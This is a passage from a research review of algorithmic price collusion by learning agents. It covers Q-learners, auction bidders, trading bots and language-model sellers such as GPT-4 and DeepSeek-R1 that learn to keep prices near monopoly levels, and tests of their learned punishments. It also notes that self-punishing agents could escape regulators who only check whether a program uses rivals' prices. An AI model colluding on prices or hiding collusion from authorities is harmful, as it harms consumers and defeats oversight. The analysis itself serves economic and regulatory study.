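After 50,000 periods, the average profit gain over 100 runs was about 30 percent, with individual runs between 10 and 60 percent, whereas sellers that chose prices at random would have a gain of about 40 percent. In 36 percent of Frick's tests, a one-period undercut did not pay. With three sellers, the average gain fell to about 25 percent, again in the direction theory predicts. Agents with no reason to discount the future earned much less than Q-learners with δ = 0.95, although the comparison also reflects different algorithms and far shorter training.

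Frick also tested proximal policy optimisation, another neural-network method, which reached gains above 80 percent in about 5,000 periods. Its agents charged high prices whatever their rivals did, so the method that reached high prices fastest in these simulations did not rely on threats. The slower soft actor-critic agents sometimes learned to punish, but their 50,000 periods would take almost six years if sellers repriced every hour.

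## Do the learned threats make undercutting unprofitable?

The grim-trigger condition compares the gain from undercutting with the loss from the low prices that follow. Researchers can measure both for a pair of trained agents, because two frozen policies determine every later price. Calvano and colleagues took agents that had settled on high prices and forced one of them to undercut for one period, at the price that would earn the most against the rival's current price. Both agents then followed their own Q-tables.

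The rival responded to an undercut by cutting its own price. If both agents had been charging 1.78, for example, the rival dropped to about 1.54 on average, whether the undercut was large or small. Both prices then climbed back over several periods. In about 95 percent of cases, the undercut reduced the undercutting agent's discounted profit, typically by 3 to 4 percent. Calvano and colleagues concluded that the agents had learned to punish, and had not simply failed to notice a profitable undercut.

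### A single undercut and the best deviation

Lopes de Moraes and De Losso repeated the test on 1,024 co-trained pairs with an average collusion index of 0.67. The rival cut its price in 1,013 pairs, and prices returned to their old pattern in 1,006. These counts answer den Boer and colleagues' earlier objection that averages over many sessions could hide very different price paths.

The forced undercut was unprofitable in 946 pairs, or 92 percent. On average, it earned an extra 0.035 at first and then lost 0.208 in discounted profit. Under grim trigger, both prices would fall to the competitive level forever, and a seller charging the average price of 1.775 would lose about 1.88, so the learned punishment is about a ninth as severe.

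A threat makes high prices an equilibrium only if no other deviation pays either. A seller might undercut for several periods, or time its cuts to suit the rival's reactions. There are infinitely many such plans, but a method called dynamic programming finds the best one without trying them all. Let b(s) be the price that the partner's table prescribes in situation s, where a situation is the pair of prices charged last period. If the agent charges p, it earns π(p, b(s)), and the next situation is (p, b(s)). The most it can earn from s onwards is therefore

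V(s) = max over p of { π(p, b(s)) + δV(p, b(s)) }.

With 225 situations and 15 prices, a computer can solve this easily. It starts from any guess for V, applies the formula to every situation, and repeats until the values stop changing. For each pair, Lopes de Moraes and De Losso then took the prices where the agents had settled and compared V there with the discounted profit an agent would earn by following its own table.

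The best deviation raised profit by 17.5 percent on average, with a median of 16.2 percent and a maximum of 93.7 percent. Only 124 of the 2,048 agents were playing a best reply to their partner, and both agents did so in only one pair.

A two-price example shows how a single undercut can lose money even when a longer deviation is profitable. Let T = 1, R = 0.6, P = 0.4, S = 0 and δ = 0.95. One seller's table always prescribes the high price. Its rival answers an undercut with one period at the low price and then returns to the high price, whatever the seller does. If a researcher forces the seller to undercut once, it earns 1 and then 0, because it goes back to the high price just as the rival punishes. Charging the high price in both periods would have earned it 0.6 + 0.95 × 0.6 = 1.17. But if the seller priced low in every period, it would alternate between 1 and 0.4, worth 1.38 every two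 periods, or 18 percent more than charging the high price. The forced undercut looks unprofitable partly because the seller's table prescribes a poor response to the punishment.

In the simulated market, an agent whose partner stayed at 1.775 and never reacted could earn only about 10 percent more by undercutting than by matching that price. The average gain is 17.5 percent, so many of the best plans probably exploit the partner's reactions by steering it into situations where its table prescribes an even higher price. Agents that earn less than their partners also have more to gain, which raises the average.

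A firm would struggle to find such a plan, because it would need to know its rival's whole table, and a rival that was still learning would change its responses as it lost money. The calculation rules out the explanation that high prices last because a threat makes every deviation unprofitable, but given these difficulties, it doesn't predict that the prices would soon collapse. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso conclude that the prices last because the agents never try the profitable deviations.

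### How many pairs are in equilibrium?

These results seem to contradict Calvano and colleagues, who found that both agents played a best reply on the path of play in 50.5 percent of sessions. On that path, the average agent earned only 0.2 percent less than the best available profit, and Calvano and colleagues concluded that even a very smart opponent could hardly exploit the agents.

Lopes de Moraes and De Losso suggest that the 0.2 percent is what an agent could gain by changing its price once and then returning to its own table, while their 17.5 percent is what it could gain if it could also change every later price. In the two-price example, the first measure would be zero and the second 18 percent.

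It is unclear how Calvano and colleagues calculated the shortfall. In their online appendix, they define it by comparison with a full best reply to the rival's strategy, which is what Lopes de Moraes and De Losso calculated. But in the article they say they solved a system of linear equations. The equations for a full best reply are not linear, because each contains a maximum over 15 prices. They become linear if the agent's later prices are fixed in advance, which supports the narrower reading.

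Training could also explain part of the difference. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso trained their agents for a fixed two million periods and restarted play from random prices every 10,000 periods. When they trained five pairs without restarts until the policies stopped changing, the average gain fell to 10.4 percent. Five pairs are too few to show how large the gap would be in general. Applying both calculations to the same Q-tables would separate the effect of training from that of the calculation.

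### What sets off the response

Agents respond to a price rise much as they do to a cut. When Lopes de Moraes and De Losso forced one agent up to the monopoly price, the rival lowered its price in 960 of the 1,024 pairs, to about 1.51 on average, and prices then recovered. The drop was about 0.27 after a rise and 0.30 after a cut. Epivent and Lambin (2024), in *On algorithmic collusion and reward–punishment schemes*, had already found that price rises set off price wars. Their agents sometimes settled on outcomes worse than the competitive one and punished departures from those as well. Calvano and colleagues also report that agents punish price rises, though less harshly than large cuts.

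A human cartel would have little reason to punish a member for raising its price, since the other members would gain its customers. But setting low prices after every price change can still deter undercutting, and Epivent and Lambin accept that such behaviour is possible in equilibrium.

The return to high prices is also weak evidence of a threat. Two frozen policies always end up repeating some sequence of prices, because there are only 225 situations. In 914 of the pairs that Lopes de Moraes and De Losso trained, all 225 lead to the same sequence, so prices recover after any disturbance. Even pairs with random Q-tables returned to their earlier prices in 70 percent of trials, taking 14 periods on average, while trained pairs did so in 99 percent and took 5. Calvano and colleagues had found that prices recovered from every situation in 92 percent of sessions, and took this as a sign that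 the agents had learned to restart cooperation.

The recovery fits either interpretation. Win-stay, lose-shift also returns to high prices from every situation, yet no deviation from it is profitable when δ is high enough.

Den Boer and colleagues constructed a pair of strategies that produces the same pattern without being an equilibrium. Two shops charge the high price, except in the period after shop 1 alone has undercut, when both charge the low price. If a researcher forces shop 1 to undercut, shop 2 cuts its price, both prices then return to the high level, and shop 1 loses money overall (with their payoffs, if δ is above 0.265). Yet shop 2 could undercut in every period without any response from shop 1. Forcing shop 2 to undercut would expose this flaw, but with 15 prices there are many more ways to deviate. The best-reply calculation covers all of them.

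In other tests with less bearing on deterrence, Lopes de Moraes and De Losso paired each trained agent with a program that played grim trigger and started at a high price. Within four periods, 77 percent of the agents undercut the program, which triggered permanently low prices. These agents had never encountered grim trigger and could not learn during the test. The result shows that they do not recognise an unfamiliar threat, but their own threats could still have deterred the partners they trained with.

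In another test, the agents' reactions to a rival's price correlated only weakly with the most profitable one-period replies, with an average rank correlation of 0.18. But a punishment need not be the most profitable reply to the rival's last price, since under grim trigger, an agent charges the competitive price after any undercut, large or small. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso also wrote two punishment rules by hand and showed that both fit into a table the same size as the agents' tables, so a lack of memory does not explain why the agents failed to learn one.

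### The case for learned punishment

The agents' responses still matter because they make almost every undercut unprofitable, as Calvano and colleagues found when they tested undercuts of every size. The agents also priced almost competitively when they had no memory or a δ of zero, as one would expect if high prices depend on punishment. Harsher punishments correlated with higher profits across the combinations of learning and exploration settings, with a coefficient of 0.76.

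Calvano and colleagues also point out that after a small undercut, both agents cut their prices further before raising them again. They argue that this makes sense as a punishment but would be hard to explain if prices were just returning mechanically to a resting point. This argument is weaker than it could be because a mechanical return need not be smooth. In a table with 225 situations, the path back can pass through much lower prices for no strategic reason.

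Deterrence seems to improve with training. In Calvano and colleagues' simulations, equilibrium play was more common when agents explored more, and the best deviation gained less in the five pairs that Lopes de Moraes and De Losso trained until they settled. Deterrence weakens in a changing market. When a third seller entered and left at random, Calvano and colleagues found that punishments became mild and the forced undercut was profitable in more than half of cases. The profit gain was still nearly 60 percent, so agents can keep prices well above the competitive level even where a simple undercut is profitable.

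Results from newer learning methods provide some support for the punishment explanation. Frick found a pattern of punishment and recovery in every soft actor-critic run that passed a test for equilibrium play, with less variation than among Q-learners. But Frick left out the runs in which the tested undercut was profitable. An undercut that raises profit at first can be unprofitable overall only if profits fall afterwards, so this selection made signs of punishment likely. About 20 percent of the excluded runs also showed punishment, but it was too weak to deter the undercut, and further training did not strengthen it.

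The clearest examples of complete deterrence come from markets simple enough for researchers to read the whole strategy. In the two-price market of den Boer and colleagues, many pairs learned win-stay, lose-shift, which was an equilibrium there. The Q-learning sellers in *Algorithmic and Human Collusion* also learned to punish price deviations. Q-learning can therefore produce complete deterrence, but it seems to do so much less often when agents have 15 prices to choose from.

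### Agents that trained in separate runs

All of these tests keep together the two agents that learned together. Researchers have also matched agents from different runs, which the grim-trigger condition treats no differently. In the standard market, agents with δ = 0.95 are far above the threshold of 0.39 for the monopoly price, whether or not they have met before. Yet coordination mostly disappears between strangers:

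| Study | Policies after re-pairing | Original partners | Strangers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calvano and colleagues | Still learning, no exploration | Profit gain of 85% | About 20% at first |
| Lopes de Moraes and De Losso | Frozen | Collusion index of 0.67 | 0.13 |
| *Robust Algorithmic Collusion* | Frozen | Profit gain of 70% to 87% | About 0% |

The first two results agree closely. An index of 0.13 corresponds to a price of about 1.53, and if two sellers both charged that price, their profit gain would be about 22 percent.

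When Calvano and colleagues let the new pairs continue to learn, profits recovered to somewhat below their original level, and learning took less than a tenth as long as it had originally. Turning exploration back on restored the original profits. Relearning still took tens of thousands of periods, which is a long time for firms to compete at live prices, but training offline does give agents a head start.

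The collapse shows that high prices depend on which agents are paired, but it is weaker evidence that the agents have learned no threats. Suppose one grim-trigger agent expects both sellers to charge 1.78 and another expects 1.85. Each would treat the other's price as a deviation and price low forever. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso averaged prices over all 225 starting situations, and grim trigger keeps prices high from only one of them, so even two agents with the same target would usually fail their test. Agents that had settled on the same price had an index of 0.14 with strangers, no better than the rest. To pass, agents need compatible threats and a shared way to return to high prices.

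### Overfitting to the training partner

In *Robust Algorithmic Collusion*, Eschenbaum, Mellgren and Zahn attribute the collapse to overfitting, in which a model fits its training data so closely that it fails on new data. Here, each agent's training data came from one partner. Eschenbaum and colleagues used the market of Calvano and colleagues with 20 prices instead of 15, and first paired agents from runs that differed only in their random numbers.

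Pairs that settled on the same high price had often learned different responses to an undercut. In one pair, the agents returned to the high price from any situation, while in another, some situations led to other outcomes. When an agent from the first pair played against one from the second, no situation led them to settle on the high price that both had charged in training.

In another test, agents faced a new rival whose unit cost differed from the old one's. The quality of a good was raised along with its cost to keep the possible profits the same. The profit gain was 72 percent lower on average than in training. Surprisingly, it fell most when the costs were nearly equal. Where costs differed more, the lower-cost seller earned most of the remaining gain, so the two sellers were not both benefiting from high prices.

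When the agents could keep learning without exploring, they restored a fairly high profit gain in both sets of tests, but this again took so long that Eschenbaum and colleagues think it unlikely to be feasible in a real market.

The decline in exploration during training helps explain the overfitting. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso observe that agents spend more and more of their training near the prices they are settling on. They seldom visit other situations, so their entries for those situations are based on little or outdated experience. Playing against an agent they did not train with soon puts them in those situations. Training with several partners might help, since the prisoner's dilemma agents that changed partners during training lost their pair-specific routines, though they also cooperated less.

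Lopes de Moraes and De Losso tested their explanation by giving the agents more prices without more training. The collusion index fell from 0.64 with 15 prices to 0.33 with 50, 0.24 with 100 and 0.23 with 200. They attribute the fall to exploration being spread over more situations. But a table for 200 prices has eight million entries, four times the number of training periods. An index of 0.24 also corresponds to a price of about 1.58, and den Boer and colleagues calculate that this is the best price against a rival that chooses at random. The agents with the most prices may therefore have learned little more than how to respond to a rival that explores at random.

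### High prices that survive a change of partner

Eschenbaum and colleagues found that agents with less information could keep their prices high against rivals they had not trained with. Each agent remembered only its own last price and could not see its rival's. In markets with higher costs, the agents still learned to charge high prices. When their learning was frozen and they were paired with new rivals, they earned almost exactly what the original partners had.

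The result carries over because a frozen agent that cannot see its rival's price follows the same path of prices against anyone. For the same reason, it cannot punish an undercut. When the researchers let the agents keep learning with their new partners, profits were lower than with frozen policies, as one would expect if the agents began to find profitable undercuts.

Agents of this kind can still appear to follow a punishment scheme. Courthoud (2021), in *Algorithmic Collusion Detection*, showed that agents can learn to punish themselves, regardless of what their rivals do. For example, after a forced undercut, an agent's own table might lead it to set very low prices for several periods before returning to the high price. The undercut then loses money even though the rival never reacted. A seller free to choose its later prices would skip the self-punishment and keep the gain. Courthoud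 warns that authorities may miss such agents if they only check whether a program uses competitors' prices.

Eschenbaum and colleagues see the larger risk in how firms design their programs. Rival firms could train their agents separately and still keep prices high if they coordinated on what the agents observe. The researchers want authorities to look for such coordination. But if each agent remembers only its own past prices, either firm could profit by switching to a program that undercuts, because the other firm's frozen program would never respond.

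## Bidding and trading agents

Competing buyers can face the same dilemma as competing sellers. If two advertisers bid for the same space on a web page, they both benefit from bidding low, but either could win every time by bidding slightly more than the other.

In a first-price auction, the highest bidder wins and pays its own bid. Suppose two bidders both value the item at 1 and can bid 0.05, 0.10 and so on up to 0.95, with a coin toss to settle ties. If both bid 0.05, each wins half the time and earns R = 0.95/2 = 0.475 on average. A bidder that raises its bid to 0.10 always wins and earns T = 0.90, while its rival earns S = 0. If both bid 0.95, each earns P = 0.05/2 = 0.025, and neither can gain by changing its bid alone. Under grim trigger, both bid 0.05 until someone bids more, and then both bid 0.95 forever. This is an equilibrium when

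δ ≥ (0.90 − 0.475)/(0.90 − 0.025), or about 0.49.

Banchio and Skrzypacz (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and Auction Design*, derive the threshold for m equally spaced bids, (m−2)/(2m−3), which approaches 1/2 as the steps between bids shrink. Two sellers of identical goods face the same threshold because cutting a price is equivalent to raising a bid. A winning bid of 0.10 for an item worth 1 leaves a profit of 0.90, as does a sale at 0.90 for a seller with no costs, and in both games whoever accepts the smaller profit wins.

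In a second-price auction, the highest bidder wins but pays the other's bid. Against a rival that bids 0.05, any higher bid earns 0.95, so T is slightly larger and the threshold rises to 0.51. The bidders could also take turns winning, and punish anyone who wins out of turn by bidding 0.95 forever. With 19 possible bids, the lowest discount factors that sustain each scheme are as follows:

| Scheme | First-price auction | Second-price auction |
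|---|---|---|
| Both bid 0.05 | 0.49 | 0.51 |
| Taking turns to win | about 0.6 | 0.03 |

Bidders can easily take turns winning a second-price auction because the bidder whose turn it is can bid 0.95 and still pay only 0.05. A rival that tried to win out of turn would have to pay 0.95. In theory, second-price auctions should therefore be about as open to collusion as first-price auctions, or more so.

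### Low bids in one auction but not the other

Banchio and Skrzypacz simulated Q-learning agents bidding in 1,000 runs of a million auctions each. The average winning payment was 0.95 in second-price auctions, the competitive level, but only 0.24 in first-price auctions. The agents had no memory of past auctions and explored less over time. They started with optimistic values and used a discount factor δ of 0.99 and a learning rate of 0.05.

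The grim-trigger condition cannot explain this difference. The agents' δ was far above every threshold in the table, so the condition allows low bids in both auctions. However, the agents lacked the memory needed to carry out a threat. Their frozen policies could therefore form only competitive equilibria, so bids should have been high in both auctions.

Banchio and Skrzypacz trace the difference to what happens after one agent outbids the other. Suppose both bid 0.30 in a first-price auction and earn 0.35 on average. One agent then discovers that a bid of 0.35 wins every time and earns 0.65. Higher bids also win but cost more, so it stays at 0.35. Its rival now earns nothing, tries other bids and may settle on 0.35 too. Both then earn 0.325, less than when they both bid 0.30, and with some luck they move back down together. This is the same coupling of errors described earlier, with 19 bids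 instead of two prices.

In a second-price auction, an agent that outbids a rival's bid of 0.30 pays 0.30 whether it bids 0.35 or 0.95. It has no reason to stay just above its rival, so the two agents' bids tend to become equal again at a higher level, and eventually both reach 0.95.

The researchers tested this explanation against three others:

- **A second-price auction is simpler.** Bidding 0.95 is never worse there than bidding less, whatever the rival does. But when the winner paid a mixture of the two bids, which removes this property, agents still competed fully as long as the mixture was close to the second price.
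- **Profitable deviations are harder to find in a first-price auction.** If both agents bid 0.20, only bids between 0.20 and 0.60 are profitable deviations, whereas in a second-price auction every higher bid is. Restricting experiments to neighbouring bids removed most of this difference but hardly changed the results.
- **Agents never discover low bids in a second-price auction.** When both agents started at 0.40 and explored enough, they returned to competitive bids in the second-price auction but not in the first-price one.

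Adding an artificial push towards lower bids produced low bids in second-price auctions. This supports the proposed explanation but does not prove it, since such a push would probably lower bids whatever the original cause.

Other changes affected the agents in ways that the grim-trigger condition does not predict. With three bidders in a first-price auction, the threshold is about 0.66, yet agents colluded less at δ = 0.99 and did so again at δ = 0.999. In another experiment, agents coordinated on a bid of 0.05 more often after the researchers added useless bids of zero and below, although these leave the threshold for sharing that bid unchanged. Against a rival that bids at random, the added bids raised the chance that 0.05 wins from about 5 percent to almost 30 percent, so the agents gave it a higher estimated value early in training.

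### Telling bidders what would have won

When Google moved its display-advertising auctions from second-price to first-price in 2019, it also began telling bidders the lowest bid that would have won. Agents can use this information to update their estimates for all bids at once, and the same synchronous updating made pricing agents compete. Banchio and Skrzypacz found that agents updating this way raised their first-price bids to about 0.90. An agent that then raised its bid from 0.90 to 0.95 would win every auction but earn the same average profit.

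Disclosure could also make collusion easier. Banchio and Skrzypacz acknowledge that agents with memory might use the same information to watch each other's bids and punish deviations.

### How the auction result has held up

Later papers treat the result mainly as a finding about Q-learning. *Revenue in First- and Second-Price Display Advertising Auctions* (2023) describes it as evidence about specific implementations in which both bidders use the same algorithm. *Designing Auctions when Algorithms Learn to Bid* (2023) points out that the main bidding systems on advertising platforms spread a fixed budget across many auctions instead of learning the value of each bid by repeated play. If the gap between the two auction formats comes from Q-learning, a platform that chose its format because of it could be making a mistake.

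Research from 2026 supports the view that these low bids do not depend on threats. *The Computable but Not Learnable Information-Value-Free Equilibria and Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion* (2026) attributes them to statistical errors by agents that cannot learn a scheme of reward and punishment. *Domination-Avoiding Learning Agents Cannot Collude* (2026) concerns learners that avoid dominated actions, which are worse than some alternative whatever the rival does. Cooperating in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma is dominated, so memoryless Q-learners that cooperate are not in this class.

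It is less clear whether the low bids would last indefinitely. Banchio and Skrzypacz still found low bids after 100 million auctions with a constant exploration rate of 0.1 percent, although the agents kept moving between different low bids. But Xu and Zhao's analysis of memoryless agents implies that reaching competitive prices can take an extremely long time when δ is close to 1, so 100 million auctions may be too few to reach them.

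### Punishment when nobody has cheated

The grim-trigger condition assumes that players see each other's actions, but bidders often learn only whether they won, and traders see a price that depends on many people's orders. Green and Porter (1984), in *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information*, studied firms in a similar position. Each firm chooses how much to produce and sees the market price, but not its rivals' output. A low price may mean that a rival produced more or that demand was weak.

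In their model, firms restrict output as long as the price stays above a trigger level. If it falls below that level, they compete for a while and then restrict output again. In equilibrium nobody cheats, so every price war follows a chance fall in price, and the firms know this. They must still compete when the price falls, because cheating would become profitable if they ignored low prices.

The same reasoning changes the condition in the two-shop example. Suppose the shops cannot see each other's prices, but both see whether a period was good or bad. A period is bad with probability q if both price high and with a larger probability q′ if one undercuts, and T and R are now average profits. If the shops price low forever after the first bad period, undercutting adds T − R to profit now but raises the risk of losing the cooperative future by q′ − q. It does not pay if

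δ ≥ (T−R) / [(1−q)(T−R) + (q′−q)(R−P)].

With q = 0 and q′ = 1, this is the ordinary grim-trigger condition. In the example market, with T = 1, R = 0.8 and P = 0.1, a 10 percent chance of a bad period when nobody cheats gives these thresholds:

| Chance of a bad period after an undercut | Lowest δ that sustains high prices |
|---|---|
| 100% | 0.25 |
| 50% | 0.43 |
| 20% | 0.80 |
| 12% | none is enough |

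Patience cannot make up for a signal that hardly responds to cheating. Permanent punishment also greatly reduces earnings, because a bad period arrives after ten periods on average even if nobody cheats. At δ = 0.95 and q′ = 50 percent, two shops that never forgive earn a discounted average of only 0.34 per period. With these values, pricing low for a single period after each bad one is enough to deter undercutting, and it raises the average to 0.74.

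### Traders who see only the price

*AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* (Dou, Goldstein and Ji, 2025) tested whether learning agents can collude through such a noisy signal. In its simulated market, two speculators know what an asset will be worth at the end of each period. They trade alongside noise traders, whose orders are random, and investors who ignore news and buy more when the price is low. A market maker sees the total order from the speculators and noise traders and sets the price.

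When one of two speculators buys more of an undervalued asset, it pushes the price up and reduces the other's profit, so cooperating means trading cautiously. Suppose the asset is worth 1 more than its usual price, and orders are scaled so that an order of 1 raises the price by 1. As a cartel, the speculators would each order 1/4 and earn R = 0.125. If one increased its order to 3/8, it would earn T = 0.141. In the one-shot equilibrium, each orders 1/3 and earns P = 0.111. If the speculators could see each other's orders, the grim-trigger threshold would be 9/17, or about 0.53, for information of average strength. It would be about 0.78 in the periods with the strongest information, when there is most to gain from deviating.

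The agents had a discount factor δ of 0.95, above both figures. They could condition their orders on the asset's current value and on last period's value and price, but not on each other's orders. Dou and colleagues ran 1,000 sessions for each setting and let each continue until the agents' strategies had not changed for a million periods.

Two parameters mattered most. The first, σu, is the standard deviation of the noise traders' orders. The second, ξ, measures how strongly the investors who ignore news respond to the price. At ξ = 500, the agents colluded in different ways depending on the amount of noise:

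| | Little noise | Much noise |
|---|---|---|
| Range of σu | up to about 2.7 | from about 20 |
| Cause of cautious trading | price triggers | a shared learning bias |
| Rival's response to a forced deviation | trades aggressively next period | none |
| Effect of more noise | less collusion | more collusion |
| Effect of a higher δ | more collusion | little effect |

Between these ranges, some sessions ended in one kind of collusion and some in the other. By the model's formulas, a typical order at ξ = 500 is about 110 units, and the most profitable one-period deviation adds about 24. Noise with a standard deviation of 20 therefore moves the price almost as much as a typical deviation, which helps explain why price triggers stop working there.

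Agents earned about 54 per period at both low noise (σu = 0.1) and high noise (σu = 100), and less at intermediate levels. At σu = 0.1, their profit was about three quarters of the way from the competitive profit to the cartel profit. This was only about 10 percent above the competitive profit, because even a perfect cartel would earn 12.5 percent more than competing speculators. Goldstein (2026), in *AI Trading in Financial Markets*, summarises this pattern as collusion at low and high noise but not in the middle, although the 2025 paper reports profits above the competitive level throughout.

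### Price triggers with little noise

To look for triggers, Dou and colleagues added an unexpected noise order that moved the price against the agents. On average, the agents ignored an order 0.25 percent the size of their own. Orders of 2.5, 11.5 and 15 percent led them to trade more aggressively in the next period, with similar increases for all three sizes, and slightly more aggressively in the period after that. As in Green and Porter's model, the agents punished even though neither had deviated. When the researchers removed the previous period's price from the agents' memory, collusion disappeared.

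The agents learn this without working out why the price moved. Early in training, aggressive trading earns more against a rival that trades at random, so both agents adopt it. Their profits then fall, and they lower their estimates of what aggressive trading earns. After periods when the price moved only moderately, they eventually rate cautious trading higher. If both then trade cautiously, the price again moves only moderately, which returns them to the same situation. After large price movements, they still rate aggressive trading highest.

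The response closely resembles a theoretical price-trigger equilibrium, partly because the researchers chose that equilibrium's trigger level and the length and probability of punishment to match the agents' behaviour. The fact that the agents ignored small shocks and the effect of removing the price are stronger evidence than this resemblance. Dou and colleagues say only that the agents' strategies are approximately an equilibrium, based on tests in which no small deviation was profitable. Such tests could miss longer plans like those that Lopes de Moraes and De Losso found profitable in the pricing market.

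### A learning bias with much noise

When there is a lot of noise, agents can infer too little about the rival's order from the price to support a trigger strategy. They still learn to trade cautiously, because they correct overestimates more readily than underestimates. Suppose the true value of a large, aggressive order is 10.2 and that of a small, cautious one is 10. If a lucky shock raises the agent's estimate for the aggressive order to 11, the agent keeps using it, and the estimate soon falls back towards 10.2. If an unlucky shock lowers the estimate to 9.5, the agent switches to the cautious order and rarely returns, so the error remains. Noise affects profits from large orders more than profits from small ones, so agents mostly abandon the large ones.

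Dou and colleagues call this "artificial stupidity" and the use of price triggers "artificial intelligence". Both agents benefit from the bias, since each faces a more cautious rival. A higher δ makes little difference because the agents' caution doesn't depend on a threat of future losses. Varying δ can therefore help distinguish the two mechanisms where profits alone cannot.

At ξ = 5, the agents relied on the learning bias at both noise levels tested in this way, σu = 0.1 and σu = 100. Dou and colleagues explain that when few investors ignore news, the market maker concentrates on setting an accurate price. Speculators must therefore trade cautiously to protect their information, which makes their orders hard to infer from the price. The researchers' parameter values also allow a simpler explanation. Under their pricing formula, an order of a given size moves the price about 100 times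 as much at ξ = 5 as at ξ = 500, so the agents' orders are about 100 times smaller. Relative to those orders, noise of 0.1 at ξ = 5 is as large as noise of 10 would be at ξ = 500, a level between the two ranges in the table.

The agents needed between 20 million and 50 billion periods to settle. Dou and colleagues address the concern about slow learning by saying that hedge funds often train trading programs in simulated markets before using them. But the agents in these experiments learned together, while two funds would normally train their programs separately. Price triggers might fail against a rival the agent did not train with, as the punishments in the pricing market mostly did. The learning bias is more likely to persist, since it does not depend on how a particular rival reacts.

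### When the temptation changes over time

*Financial Market Fragility in the Era of AI Planning* (Dou, 2026) presents further work by Dou, Goldstein and Ji on agents that anticipate how their trades will affect later prices. These agents can buy together to inflate a bubble and then coordinate their selling, profiting from investors who buy when prices rise.

This scheme is harder to sustain than steady cautious trading because the incentive to deviate changes. Once the bubble is large, following the original plan is no longer in each speculator's interest. If no large bubble forms, the others have little way to punish a deviation. The incentive to comply therefore has to hold separately at each stage, which a single comparison of T, R and P cannot establish. Agents with planning modules still learned to coordinate in the simulations, using what Dou calls compounded price-trigger rules.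 Goldstein reports that Q-learners without planning behaved differently, and that sustaining the scheme takes more than the simple price triggers of the earlier experiments.

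## Language-model sellers and commercial pricing software

A pricing agent built on a language model starts out already trained on a vast amount of text, including accounts of how firms compete. To get a price, a firm sends the model a prompt that describes the task and lists recent prices and sales. The model usually stays the same from one period to the next, but the agent adapts because each new prompt contains newer market data and the notes the agent wrote in earlier periods.

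Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026), in *How language model agents reshape price competition*, stress that a language-model agent's goal is whatever its prompt describes in words. The agent has no Q-values and no formula for adding up future profits, so it has no discount factor δ. A firm can write a value of δ into the prompt, but nothing guarantees that the model will use it to weigh future profits.

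### High prices within 300 periods

In the first main study, *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) put two GPT-4 agents into the market used by Calvano and colleagues for 300 periods. Q-learners typically need at least 400,000 periods to settle in that market. The agents saw up to 100 periods of prices and their own sales and profits, but not the demand formula. The prompt told them to maximise long-run profit and did not mention collusion or retaliation.

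The researchers compared two versions of the prompt, with 21 runs each. One version repeated the instruction to do nothing that undermines profitability. Agents given this version earned close to the monopoly profit and sometimes charged more than the monopoly price. The other version included a reminder that pricing below a competitor usually sells more. Agents given that version charged an average price of 1.69, against a competitive price of 1.47, and their profit gain was about 55 percent. The reminder added no new information, since agents with either prompt answered yes all 20 times when asked whether undercutting sells more. Both versions describe the same market and long-run goal, so the grim-trigger condition cannot explain the difference.

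Wording mattered even more in a first-price auction with two bidders. Agents reminded that low bids mean low payments earned an average of 11.5 percent of the item's value, while those reminded that high bids win more often earned 0.6 percent.

Fish and colleagues also looked for signs that the threat of a price war affected the agents' pricing. Only 239 of the 88,419 sentences in the agents' plans mentioned a price war, and 221 of those were closer in meaning to avoiding one than to starting one. When the researchers returned to early periods of finished runs and replaced an agent's notes with a sentence advising it to avoid a price war, the agent set substantially higher prices. Agents also tended to lower their prices for several periods after a rival cut its own.

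This resembles the reasoning behind grim trigger. The tests show that worrying about price wars raises prices, but they do not measure whether the rival's actual response would have made undercutting unprofitable.

In February 2026 Fish and colleagues repeated the experiment with GPT-5.2 and the first prompt. The average price was 1.79, but the profit gain was about 43 percent. Two sellers that always charged 1.79 would have a gain of 89 percent, so prices must have varied a good deal between sellers, periods or runs.

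### Writing patience into the prompt

Fish and colleagues tested one instruction about discounting, replacing the second prompt's emphasis on long-run profit with a statement that earlier profit is always preferable to later profit. The average price hardly changed, from 1.689 to 1.685, and the agents' plans mentioned price wars more often. This is a weak test of the condition because the instruction doesn't specify a discount factor. A seller with a δ of 0.95 also prefers earlier profit but is patient enough to sustain the monopoly price in this market.

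In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026) derived the usual grim-trigger threshold for two sellers, then told agents in the same market to use a discount factor (δ) of either 0.95 or 0. Most of their agents ran a version of DeepSeek-R1, an open model trained to reason before answering. They repeated some of the tests with OpenAI's GPT-5-mini. The table shows average prices. In theory, the competitive price is 1.47 and the monopoly price is 1.92.

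| Stated δ of the two sellers | DeepSeek-R1 | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 and 0.95 | 1.80 | 2.31 |
| 0.95 and 0 | 1.62 | 2.00 |
| 0 and 0 | 1.47 | 1.05 |

Prices rise with the stated δ for both models, as theory predicts. But the threshold for every price up to the monopoly price lies between the two δ values compared, 0 and 0.95, so the comparison cannot show whether behaviour changes near any of these thresholds.

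The GPT-5-mini agents were also far from maximising profit. Two sellers that both charge 2.31 have a profit gain of only 14 percent, because so many customers buy nothing. At the other extreme, an agent told to care only about the current period charged 1.05, when charging 1.33 would have more than tripled that period's profit. It seems to have treated a δ of 0 as an instruction to compete hard.

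The condition as Keppo and colleagues apply it requires both sellers to be patient, yet prices stayed 10 percent above the competitive level in the mixed pair, where one DeepSeek-R1 agent had a δ of 0. A wider choice of prices could explain this, since their model allows only two. If the impatient seller always makes the best one-period reply to its rival's last price, the patient seller earns most by charging about 1.65, to which the best reply is about 1.55. In the run that Keppo and colleagues describe in detail, the patient agent charged 1.65 and the impatient one 1.60. The patient agent may have been leading the price up without deterring its rival from anything.

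Keppo and colleagues also varied the number of DeepSeek-R1 sellers, keeping the stated δ at 0.95. They compared every result with the competitive price for two sellers, although that price falls as sellers are added. The collusion index below uses the correct competitive and monopoly prices for each market.

| Sellers | Threshold at the monopoly price | Average price | Collusion index |
|---|---|---|---|
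| 2 | 0.39 | 1.80 | 0.73 |
| 3 | 0.49 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 4 | 0.56 | 1.63 | 0.42 |
| 5 | 0.62 | 1.51 | 0.26 |

The price for five sellers is the lowest price in the final period, averaged over runs, because these agents never settled. The condition holds in all four markets. Collusion falls as the threshold rises from three sellers to five, but it increases from two sellers to three.

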